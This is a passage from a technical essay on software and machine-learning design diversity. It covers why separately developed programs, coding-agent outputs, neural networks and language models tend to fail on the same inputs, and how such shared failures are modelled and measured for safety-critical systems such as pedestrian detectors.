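Different mistakes can also cause coincident failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated, and sometimes were in different parts of the programs, but were triggered by the same unusual inputs. To measure independence, a developer therefore has to run both programs and record which inputs each one gets wrong, because reading the programs and counting the faults they share would miss these failures.

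### Avizienis's objections

Avizienis and his former students argued that the experiment had tested careless programming rather than N-version programming. In their view, a strict development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They pointed to their own UCLA experiment, in which six two-person teams wrote flight control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

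Knight and Leveson replied that this counts faults rather than failures. UCLA had published no failure rates and, as far as they could find, had never tested for independence. Testing at UCLA after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical, a much higher proportion of identical faults than before. This suggests that shared faults may be harder to remove by testing than other faults. An earlier study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson also found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused coincident failures.

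The critics said that Knight and Leveson's programs were of poor quality. But the programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The critics also objected that the six-page specification left little room for different designs, while UCLA's was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson answered that the extra pages described algorithms and data structures and so made the UCLA programs more alike.

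Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer. If they fail in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that failing to produce an output is also a failure, and that voting on each output separately gave the same results. Joseph's distinction still matters for a system with a safe state, such as a railway that can turn its signals red, but much less for an aircraft that needs a control command at every moment.

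The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led experiment in which 20 programs from four universities again did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of their critics, took part, and the development method was close to UCLA's.

However, the programmers in these experiments were all students. Ashmore and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed used software developed under a rigorous process like the one for aircraft. Such a process would probably reduce the number of faults, but there is no evidence that it would make the remaining failures independent.

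### Eckhardt and Lee's model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already explained mathematically why separately developed programs do not fail independently. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. θ(x) is near 0 for an easy input and near 1 for an input that almost every program fails on.

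Suppose a developer picks one of these programs at random and runs it on a random input from operational use. The probability that it fails is the average difficulty:

P(one fails) = E[θ]

Now the developer picks two programs separately. On a particular input, each fails with probability θ(x), and since neither choice affects the other, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

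P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure under independence from the previous section, p₁ × p₂ with equal probabilities. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so two separately written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is hard to imagine for a real program.

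For example, suppose 1% of inputs have a θ of 0.5 and the rest are so easy that no program fails on them. A single program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is a hundred times what it would be if their failures were independent (0.005² = 0.000025). When one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too, even though the programmers have not influenced each other.

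On an input with difficulty θ, a majority vote among three programs fails with probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³

For θ = 0.5, this is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5. The vote therefore fails on half of the hard inputs, so its overall failure probability is 0.005, the same as a single program's.

The result depends on how the difficulty is spread. In each row of this table, a single program fails with probability 0.005:

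| Which inputs are hard | Two programs both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, θ = 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 5% of inputs, θ = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 1% of inputs, θ = 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% of inputs, θ = 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

In the last row, voting makes the system worse, because on the hard inputs most programs are wrong and outvote the correct one. A vote among five would be worse still, at 0.0059. Adding versions makes failure less likely on inputs where θ is below one half and more likely where it is above. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight of the 27 programs failed on the hardest inputs, a θ of about 0.3, which is why voting worked fairly well there.

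The model describes the average over all pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair can do much better or worse, and two programs could even fail on entirely different inputs. Applying the model also requires θ for every input, which a developer with two or three versions can't estimate. The model is therefore a reason not to multiply failure probabilities, but it doesn't provide a better number.

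### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same pool of possible programs. A developer can try to make the pools differ by requiring the teams to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes this forced diversity from natural diversity, in which each team chooses its own methods.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to cover it. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the probability that both versions fail is

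P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Bev Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that programs written by the two methods could then, theoretically, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

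Suppose one team must detect straight lines by measuring angles, and another by calculating the area of the triangle formed by the points. For each method, the probability θ that a program fails is 0.5 on 1% of inputs, but not necessarily the same 1%.

| Method A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0025 | 100 times as often |
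| One in 10 | 0.00025 | 10 times as often |
| One in 100 | 0.000025 | The same |
| None | 0 | Never |

Even a small overlap makes the two versions fail together more often than independent versions would. To claim independence, a developer would have to show that the overlap is one in 100 or less, which is usually impossible to know before building and testing both versions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of these models, reports clear evidence that diversity improves reliability to some extent, but also that it remains difficult to work out how reliable a particular system is.

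Writing each version in a different programming language is an easy way to force diversity, and some evidence supports it. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of over 36,000 programs from a programming website. Programs in different languages were more diverse, partly because some mistakes, such as errors in a for-loop, are more likely in C than in Pascal. But the benefit of using several versions shrank as the programs became more reliable, and safety-critical programs have to be very reliable.

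### Coding agents repeat the experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment using coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Writing the experiment's 27 programs used to be expensive, but a coding agent can now produce each one cheaply.

Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, tried to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong outputs.

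On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2).

Most of the coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs calculated the circumcircle instead, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same when the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but they can differ greatly for a flat triangle. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

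The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two other programs both failed on the remaining 10. Counting the groups of three programs whose majority vote would fail under this pattern provides a check. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 programs and another 46 contain the other pair. The total is 5,452, the same as the number of groups that failed in the experiment.

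If this pattern is right, one program's failure predicted failure in the others even more strongly than in 1986. When one program failed, any given other program had about a one in seven chance of failing too.

Changing the language did not prevent the mistake. Each of the three languages had 419 coincident failures, when only 3 to 24 would be expected if the programs failed independently. This is consistent with van der Meulen and Revilla, because a language can affect how often someone writes a faulty loop but not whether they confuse two circles. Changing the agent did not prevent the mistake either, although all the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex were free of failures.

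### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice, even though the programs' failures are not independent. Their main evidence is that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three programs using a majority vote. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

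These figures are correct but make voting look more effective than it was. Any two failure-free programs outvote the third, however bad it is. With 27 failure-free programs out of 48, the number of groups that contain at least two is

(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296

In 87% of the groups that never failed, most of the programs made no errors on these inputs, so the group was certain to succeed. Of the 7,000 groups with at most one error-free program, where voting had to combine imperfect programs, only 1,548 (22%) never failed.

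The drop in the average is mostly due to one program, whose 10,469 failures are 56% of all the failures in the experiment. The other programs almost always outvote it. Without it, a single program averages 173 failures. If 17 of the remaining programs share the 419 failures, as the counts suggest, a group of three averages about 123, so voting removes 29% of the failures instead of 66%. If the programs had failed independently at their original rates, a group of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

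Voting is still useful to a developer who does not know which programs are faulty. But a developer who has an oracle and can run a million tests would know to discard the 21 programs that failed. The remaining 27 have no recorded failures, so the experiment can't show whether voting among them would help. That is the case that matters for safety-critical software, since a developer would not deliberately install a version with a known fault.

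Cheap versions may be more valuable during development. On each of the 429 inputs, most of the 48 programs were right and at least two were wrong, so comparing all their outputs would have exposed the circle mistake without an oracle. An engineer could then have corrected it before choosing a program to install. Comparing outputs would miss any mistake that all the programs share, and comparing only two programs would miss far more.

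### A broader test of generated programs

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming contest problems, rather than the single missile defence problem. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about ten ordinary tests and 21 edge cases per problem.

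If two programs fail *F₁* and *F₂* of *T* tests independently, they should share *F₁F₂/T* failures on average. For two programs that each fail two of ten tests, that is 0.4 shared failures. If they fail the same two tests, the number of shared failures is three standard deviations above the expected number. Across all pairs, the average was 2.0 standard deviations above the expected number for ordinary tests and 3.4 for edge cases. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

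The calculation treats all tests for a problem as equally hard. Some of the excess may therefore come from difficult tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than from similar reasoning by the models, though a voter fails in either case.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of independence survived. A single program was fully correct with an average probability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, which is only 43% and 44% of the gain that independent programs would have achieved. The source of the programs made a clear difference:

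| How the three programs were chosen | Share of the independent gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models is therefore the most effective of the three options, and rewording the prompt hardly helps. But no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 0.97 with voting, while one of the two models reached 0.98 on its own. A developer with a limited budget might do better to look for the best model than to add weaker ones.

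Programs that seemed to fail differently often had the same fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs used only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it.

The study left out the largest models, and contest problems are much smaller than most real systems. It describes such problems as a best case for independence, because each has a clear specification and one correct behaviour. But it also selected problems that were neither trivial nor impossible for earlier models, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often a component would fail after a team had developed and tested it for years.

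### Mistakes in the shared specification

Every version in these experiments came from the same specification. Ashmore and colleagues cite DO-178C's warning that any work completed before the versions separate can still introduce errors the versions share. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an input for which the requirement is wrong has a θ of 1, meaning that every version fails on it. An example is 5,500 feet when the altitude requirement gives the wrong limit.

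An ambiguous requirement can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Ron and colleagues found one in the conditions about angles, where a programmer could compare either the angle inside a corner with one threshold or the angle outside it with another. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires a comparison function that ignores small relative differences. The same difference in degrees is a larger fraction of a small angle than of a large one, so the two methods can give different answers near the thresholds.

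It is less clear how many coincident failures come from specifications. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but the main one, the circle mistake, does not fit this explanation well. The specification requires a test of whether points fit inside a circle, which has only one correct answer. Knight and Leveson also did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They thought the common faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect the shared specification, but that there is no known published study that tests the idea.

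A developer could have separate people write separate specifications. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which C. V. Ramamoorthy's team wrote two specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before any programming began. The comparison exposed errors in the specifications. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in three languages, but one person wrote them all, so that person's misunderstandings could appear in all three.

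Making a single specification more detailed leaves less room for misreading. But if the specification also prescribes the algorithms, as UCLA's 64-page document did, the teams write more similar programs, and any error in those algorithms appears in every version.

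## Building learned models that differ enough to help

Training a second network takes extra computation rather than extra programming, as Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020) note in *New Wine in an Old Bottle*, so a developer does not need a second team of programmers. The hard part is getting the second network to fail on different inputs from the first.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors both miss a person in a dark coat at night. Both networks may be poor at detecting faint shapes. They may have learned from the same pictures, few of them taken at night, or from labels made by people who overlooked pedestrians in dark coats. The camera may not have recorded the person at all. Each way of making the versions dissimilar removes only some of these causes.

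Two papers applied N-version programming to learned models in 2019. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, distinguished between using different models and giving one model different inputs, such as pictures from two cameras. In an example with assumed numbers, a model fails on 20% of inputs. If a second model shares half of those failures, both fail on 10% of inputs. If the first model is instead given a second picture and repeats 40% of its failures, both attempts fail on 8%. If the failures were independent, both attempts would fail on 4%.

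In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) varied the training process, the network and the training data in experiments on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). All three variations helped, and independent training data reduced shared errors the most.

### Random seeds and network designs

The easiest way to vary a network is to change its random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. A new seed removes errors that come from an unlucky training run, but it leaves the design, data, labels and camera the same.

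Changing the order of the training data sometimes has no effect on a network's output. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, found none when they trained networks on the same digits in a different order. This may not be typical, because they used very compact networks with one-bit or two-bit weights.

Language models are a rough parallel because their answers also vary at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities and subtracted the average error for each question and run. The remaining errors in two answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, so averaging several answers cancels them out, but it cannot remove an error that every answer shares.

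Changing the architecture goes further, because it can remove a weakness built into one design. It costs more design work, and the second design may be less accurate. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained five kinds of model on the same 60,000 digits and tested them on another 10,000. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which examines an image patch by patch, made 109 errors. The other models were a larger CNN, a "dense" network without the patches, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine, or SVM, which draws boundaries between classes. The published totals give these overlaps:

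| Pair | Errors of each | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and random forest | 109 and 293 | 82 | 3.2 |
| CNN and SVM | 109 and 296 | 73 | 3.2 |
| Random forest and SVM | 293 and 296 | 170 | 8.7 |
| CNN and dense network | 109 and 155 | 56 | 1.7 |
| CNN and larger CNN | 109 and 89 | 46 | 1.0 |
| Dense network and larger CNN | 155 and 89 | 46 | 1.4 |

A random forest works very differently from a CNN, yet it failed on 82 of the 109 images that the CNN got wrong. The larger CNN, the model most similar to the CNN, failed on only 46 of them. A weaker model probably fails on most of the images that are hard for a stronger one, and on many others.

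A majority vote among the CNN, the forest and the SVM made 193 errors, far more than the CNN alone. The two weaker models corrected 20 of the CNN's errors but outvoted it on 104 images it had classified correctly. A vote among the three neural networks made 90 errors, one more than the best single network. If the versions had failed independently, the two votes would have made about 15 and 4 errors respectively.

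A less accurate version can still be useful for a particular kind of input. On 2,520 pictures of Belgian traffic signs, the dense network made 247 errors and the CNN made 130. But the dense network recognised all 45 stop signs while the CNN missed three, although with so few stop signs the difference could easily be luck.

Doran and Reif tested pairs of networks that give an answer only when they agree. A convolutional network alone made 39 to 49 errors in 10,000 digits. Two convolutional networks of different numerical precision agreed on a wrong answer for 21 to 25 digits and disagreed on another 30 to 46. When a fully connected network replaced one of them, the pair agreed on a wrong answer for 17 to 25 digits and disagreed on 144 to 158, so the more dissimilar pair was hardly safer and withheld far more answers.

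Architecture seems to matter more for detecting objects in road scenes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting missed objects and false detections as errors. On average, 19.4% of the items in an image were errors for YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector. It shared errors on 15.6% of items with YOLOv5n, an older member of its family, but on only 7.8% with FCOS, which has a different design.

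Part of that difference may reflect FCOS's higher accuracy. The largest overlap among all 21 pairs, 15.8%, was between YOLOv5n and SSD, which come from different families. SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors tested individually.

Using different architectures may also help against deliberate attacks. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three image classifiers and found that the group withstood maliciously altered images better than single models did. An attacker who knows about all three could presumably design an image that fools them all.

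### Training for disagreement

Models can differ in their training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. A developer could train one model to find pedestrians and another to estimate how much clear road lies ahead. The two would then not share a weakness in how one objective counts errors, such as giving too little weight to a distant pedestrian. But both models would still depend on the same camera, and the second would need its own labels.

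A developer can also add a term to the training objective that rewards versions for differing. *Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) argues that this is better than leaving diversity to chance, and reports better results than with standard objectives. It describes a trade-off between diversity and the accuracy of each version.

That trade-off becomes severe for accurate models. Two classifiers that both give the right answer necessarily agree, so they can disagree only when at least one is wrong:

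P(disagree) ≤ p₁ + p₂

If two models are each wrong on 0.1% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 0.2%. A training method that pushed disagreement up to 1% would have to raise their average error rate to at least 0.5%, five times the original rate. The developer needs the few remaining errors to fall on different inputs, which is much harder to train for.

Two detectors that fail independently would each need a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for both to fail together only once in a billion times. At that rate, they would disagree on fewer than four of 60,000 training images on average. The networks may also have learned to classify every training image correctly, which would leave no errors for training to make different. The training objective can reward different scores instead of different answers, but lowering the score of a correct answer brings the network closer to getting that image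 wrong.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 600 groups of classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Encouraging the members of a group to differ could help when the networks were small, but it made groups of large networks worse. Discouraging diversity in groups of large networks often did no harm.

### Separate training data and labels

Training each version on separately collected and labelled data can keep wrong labels and gaps in only one dataset from affecting both versions, but the developer has to pay for collection and labelling twice. Splitting an existing dataset is cheaper, but each version then learns from less data.

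Doran and Reif split the 60,000 digits into two halves and trained identical networks, one on each half. Adding the two networks' scores gave 99.57% accuracy, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the digits. Results were similar for the other two network types, with the pair slightly less accurate each time. Doran and Reif did not report how often both networks failed on the same digit, so the pair might still have been useful for detecting errors.

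Chen and colleagues found more benefit from independent data, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 are each a single collection, and two parts of one collection usually share its labelling rules and omissions. A car developer who collected pictures in different countries, with different cameras and separate labelling teams, would probably get more diversity than either experiment did.

Even then, some labelling mistakes would recur, because labellers, like programmers, tend to find the same cases hard. If half of all labellers overlook a dark coat at night, two people working separately will both overlook it a quarter of the time.

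Rare conditions can also be missing from both datasets. If one road image in 100,000 shows a pedestrian on a snowy night, a random collection of 60,000 images has a 55% chance of containing none. Two such collections have a 30% chance of both containing none. Deliberately collecting images of snowy nights is more reliable than hoping a second random sample will include them.

Wrong labels also make shared failures harder to measure. If two detectors correctly find a pedestrian whom the test labeller missed, the test counts a shared failure that did not happen. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a set of images chosen because models had failed on them. The best of 103 models scored 62.5%, but about half of its errors were on images whose accepted answers were all wrong.

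A wrong label can also hide a real failure if the model makes the same mistake. Correcting the labels in the study showed that in 13% of the best model's apparent successes, the model had named something that was not in the picture. Developers should therefore check the labels of test images on which the versions agree, as well as those on which they fail.

Bad labels do not explain every shared error. In the study of 15 small language models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions had little effect on the models' shared errors.

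### Pretrained backbones and suppliers

Two teams with separate data can still start from the same backbone, a network already trained on a large, general set of images, and adjust it for their own task. If the backbone ignores an important detail, such as a faint outline in the dark, both teams' detectors may ignore it too. Using different backbones avoids this shared weakness, unless they were trained on similar images. Training from scratch is safer in this respect, but it needs far more data and may produce a less accurate model.

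The best measurements of this effect come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

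Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built from the other, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two were connected. A developer who buys versions from two suppliers therefore needs to know what each supplier built its version from.

On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was about seven percentage points higher for two models from the same maker, and about eight points higher for two with the same base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often.

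*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 language models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It compared only models from different developers, so direct copying within a company could not explain the result. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, and using a different kind of architecture did not seem enough to prevent it. Similar training data is a plausible cause, but the comparison does not show that it is the cause.

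More recent models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with weaker, openly available ones, so a developer could gain diversity by adding a weaker judge but would lose some accuracy.

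How far two models differ depends on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the scores of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while several other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared 568 forecasts, the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.74. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

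Adding more models does not necessarily prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

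The questions in these tests are far harder than those a safety-critical model should face, so the error rates do not apply to a pedestrian detector. But the results give a developer little reason to expect two very good detectors to fail independently just because different companies made them.

### Altering the input

A developer can run the same model on altered copies of each image instead of training a second model. This can correct errors that depend on small variations in position, angle or noise. The model's training and the camera stay the same. The method needs no extra training, but the network must run again for each copy.

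Machida tried this with the CNN in the digit experiment. The CNN made 109 errors on the original digits, 393 when they were shifted two pixels, 691 when they were rotated 20 degrees and 128 with added noise. It misclassified only 43 digits in all four forms. Comparing the four answers would therefore have flagged at least 66 of the original 109 errors, but also 864 digits that the CNN had classified correctly in their original form.

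On the traffic signs, the alterations did not help with the three stop signs that the CNN missed, because it also missed every altered version of them. Rotation made it miss 28 others, so a system that required all four answers to agree would have accepted only 13 of the 45 stop signs.

Choosing a better alteration might help, but the right one can depend on the image. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network misread and rotated them in steps of one degree. The network recognised each at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. A system in operation could not determine which angle gives the correct answer.

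### Separate cameras and other sensors

A second camera protects against a dirty lens, a blocked view or a broken sensor, but it requires more hardware, calibration and wiring. If both cameras feed the same detector, adding the second one does not change the detector's training.

Nagao and Machida placed five simulated cameras 30 centimetres apart across the front of a car and ran YOLOv8n on each picture. On average, the detector made errors on 19.4% of the items in a scene when using the centre camera, and on 9.7% in all five views. Five different detectors using only the centre camera shared errors on 4.4%. The side cameras were at a disadvantage because the study scored them against the objects visible from the centre. But all five cameras were of the same type and viewed the same scene, so darkness or fog would affect them together.

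Radar and lidar differ more from a camera than a second camera does. Radar uses radio waves and lidar uses laser light, so both can detect an object in the dark. They also cost more, and each needs its own software and training data.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one subsystem from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar. Each produces its own model of the car's surroundings. The company calls this True Redundancy and claims the subsystems are independent enough that it can validate each separately, with much less driving data.

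Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye gave the mathematical argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They do not assume complete independence. They call two subsystems approximately independent if, for some constant *c*,

P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

With a small *c*, they conclude, about 10⁵ examples for each subsystem could replace about 10⁹ for the whole. The 3/n rule gives similar figures for a target of one joint failure in a billion demands:

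| *c* | Failure-free demands needed per subsystem |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 95,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 950,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 million |

The burden rises slowly, so a moderate amount of dependence would be tolerable, but *c* is hard to determine. In Machida's digit experiment, it was between about 20 and 47, and it was highest for the two most accurate networks. Those models shared their images and training data, so a pair that used a camera and a radar should have a lower *c*. However, at such low failure rates, confirming directly that *c* is small would take a joint test on billions of demands, the obstacle that Butler and Finelli already pointed out.

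One objection is that bad weather affects both subsystems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that fog, heavy rain and snow interfere with cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors differ because a camera may miss an object while lidar may report one that is not there. This is reasonable for light fog, but dense fog also weakens the laser signal, so lidar can miss objects too. The second subsystem then depends mainly on its radar, which fog affects much less. Glare threatens the design less because it mostly affects the cameras.

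Using different sensors does not correct an error in a shared definition of an obstacle. If the requirement lists only vehicles, cyclists and people standing or walking, both subsystems may ignore a person lying in the road. The developer would need separate people to define what each subsystem must detect, and tests with objects on neither list.

Mobileye announced in 2024 that it would stop developing its own next-generation lidar, partly because other suppliers' lidars were getting cheaper, but it continued to develop radar. The self-driving van that Volkswagen presented in June 2025, which uses Mobileye's system, still had both, with 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars.

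### Using ordinary code for one version

The most thorough change is to replace one learned version with a conventional algorithm. Such an algorithm shares no training data, labels or backbone with the other version, and the developer can verify it by ordinary methods. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining a neural network with a decision tree and a rule-based system. It cites earlier work on groups of networks as evidence that their errors are independent, but Machida's counts contradict that claim. Machida's random forest and SVM are not conventional algorithms here, because they learned from the same digits as the CNN.

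Nobody can write a rule that recognises a pedestrian in an image, so the conventional version usually has to do a simpler job. For example, it could divide the radar-measured distance to the nearest object by the closing speed, and brake if the result is less than 1.5 seconds. An object 20 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second would trigger it, since 20 ÷ 15 is about 1.3 seconds. If both readings are 12-bit, the developer can also test this rule on every possible input in seconds.

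This rule would not miss a person because of a dark coat, but it might brake for a metal drain cover. If the developer reduces such false alarms by making the rule ignore stationary objects, it will also ignore a person standing still. The simpler version is easier to verify but may be worse at the task, and it can still share a sensor or a wrong requirement with the network.

A developer can choose among these changes by listing the causes that could make both versions fail:

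| Likely shared cause | Difference that addresses it | What can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky training run | Different random seed | Design, data, labels, sensor |
| A weakness in the network's design | Different architecture | Data, labels, sensor |
| An objective that gives some errors too little weight | Different training objective | Images, sensor |
| Wrong labels in one dataset | Data labelled separately, under separate instructions | Cases that most labellers get wrong |
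| Rare conditions missing from the data | Deliberate collection of those conditions | Conditions that nobody thought of |
| A blind spot in a pretrained backbone | Backbones trained on different data, or training from scratch | The developer's own data, sensor |
| Small accidents of position or noise | Altered copies of the input | Everything about the model and the camera |
| A dirty or blocked camera | A second camera in another place | Darkness, fog, training |
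| Darkness or glare | Radar or lidar | Some weather, the definition of an obstacle |
| Errors learned from examples | Conventional algorithm | Requirement, and the sensor if both use it |
| A wrong or incomplete requirement | Separate requirements written by different people | Misunderstandings common to both writers |

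## Measuring shared failures and combining the outputs

Suppose a developer trains two networks, A and B, to read traffic signs and tests both on the same 10,000 labelled images. Each network gets 100 wrong, and 31 of those errors are on the same images. If the networks failed independently, we would expect them to share 100 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1 error.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,831 | 69 |
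| A wrong | 69 | 31 |

A voter that chooses between the two answers cannot be right on those 31 images, because neither answer is right.

### Three measures of the overlap

The joint failure rate is the share of images that both networks get wrong, here 31 of 10,000, or 0.31%. It matters most for safety, but it does not show whether the networks tend to fail together. Two networks that failed independently on 5.6% of images each would have the same joint rate, since 0.056² is about 0.0031. With only 31 shared errors, the estimate is also imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21% to 0.44%.

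The correlation φ (phi) is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images:

φ = (P(both fail) − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

φ = (0.0031 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 ≈ 0.30

B fails on 31% of the images that A gets wrong, compared with 1% of all images, even though a correlation of 0.30 sounds moderate. φ is also misleading when one network is much weaker. If B got 1,000 images wrong, including all 100 of A's errors, it could never correct A, but φ would still be 0.30.

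The ratio to independence is 31 ÷ 1 = 31. This is the constant *c* in Mobileye's argument, and Machida's digit experiment gave values between about 20 and 47. The highest possible ratio depends on how often the networks fail. It is 100 for two networks that each fail on 1% of images, and 100,000 for two that each fail on one image in 100,000. In the second case, a ratio of 31 would be a very good result, because B would fail on only about one in 3,200 of A's failures.

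A developer should therefore report all four counts in the table, so that anyone can calculate all three measures.

### Splitting the results by condition

The developer now sorts the same 10,000 images by light and weather:

| Condition | Images | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 7,000 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rainy day | 1,500 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 0.2 |
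| Dry night | 1,300 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Rainy night | 200 | 37 | 37 | 28 | 6.8 |

Rainy nights make up 2% of the images but account for 90% of the shared errors. The joint failure rate on those nights is 14%, compared with 0.31% overall. Splitting the images by light alone would give a joint failure rate of 2% at night, and splitting by weather alone would give 1.7% in rain, so the developer has to split by both to find the 14% rate.

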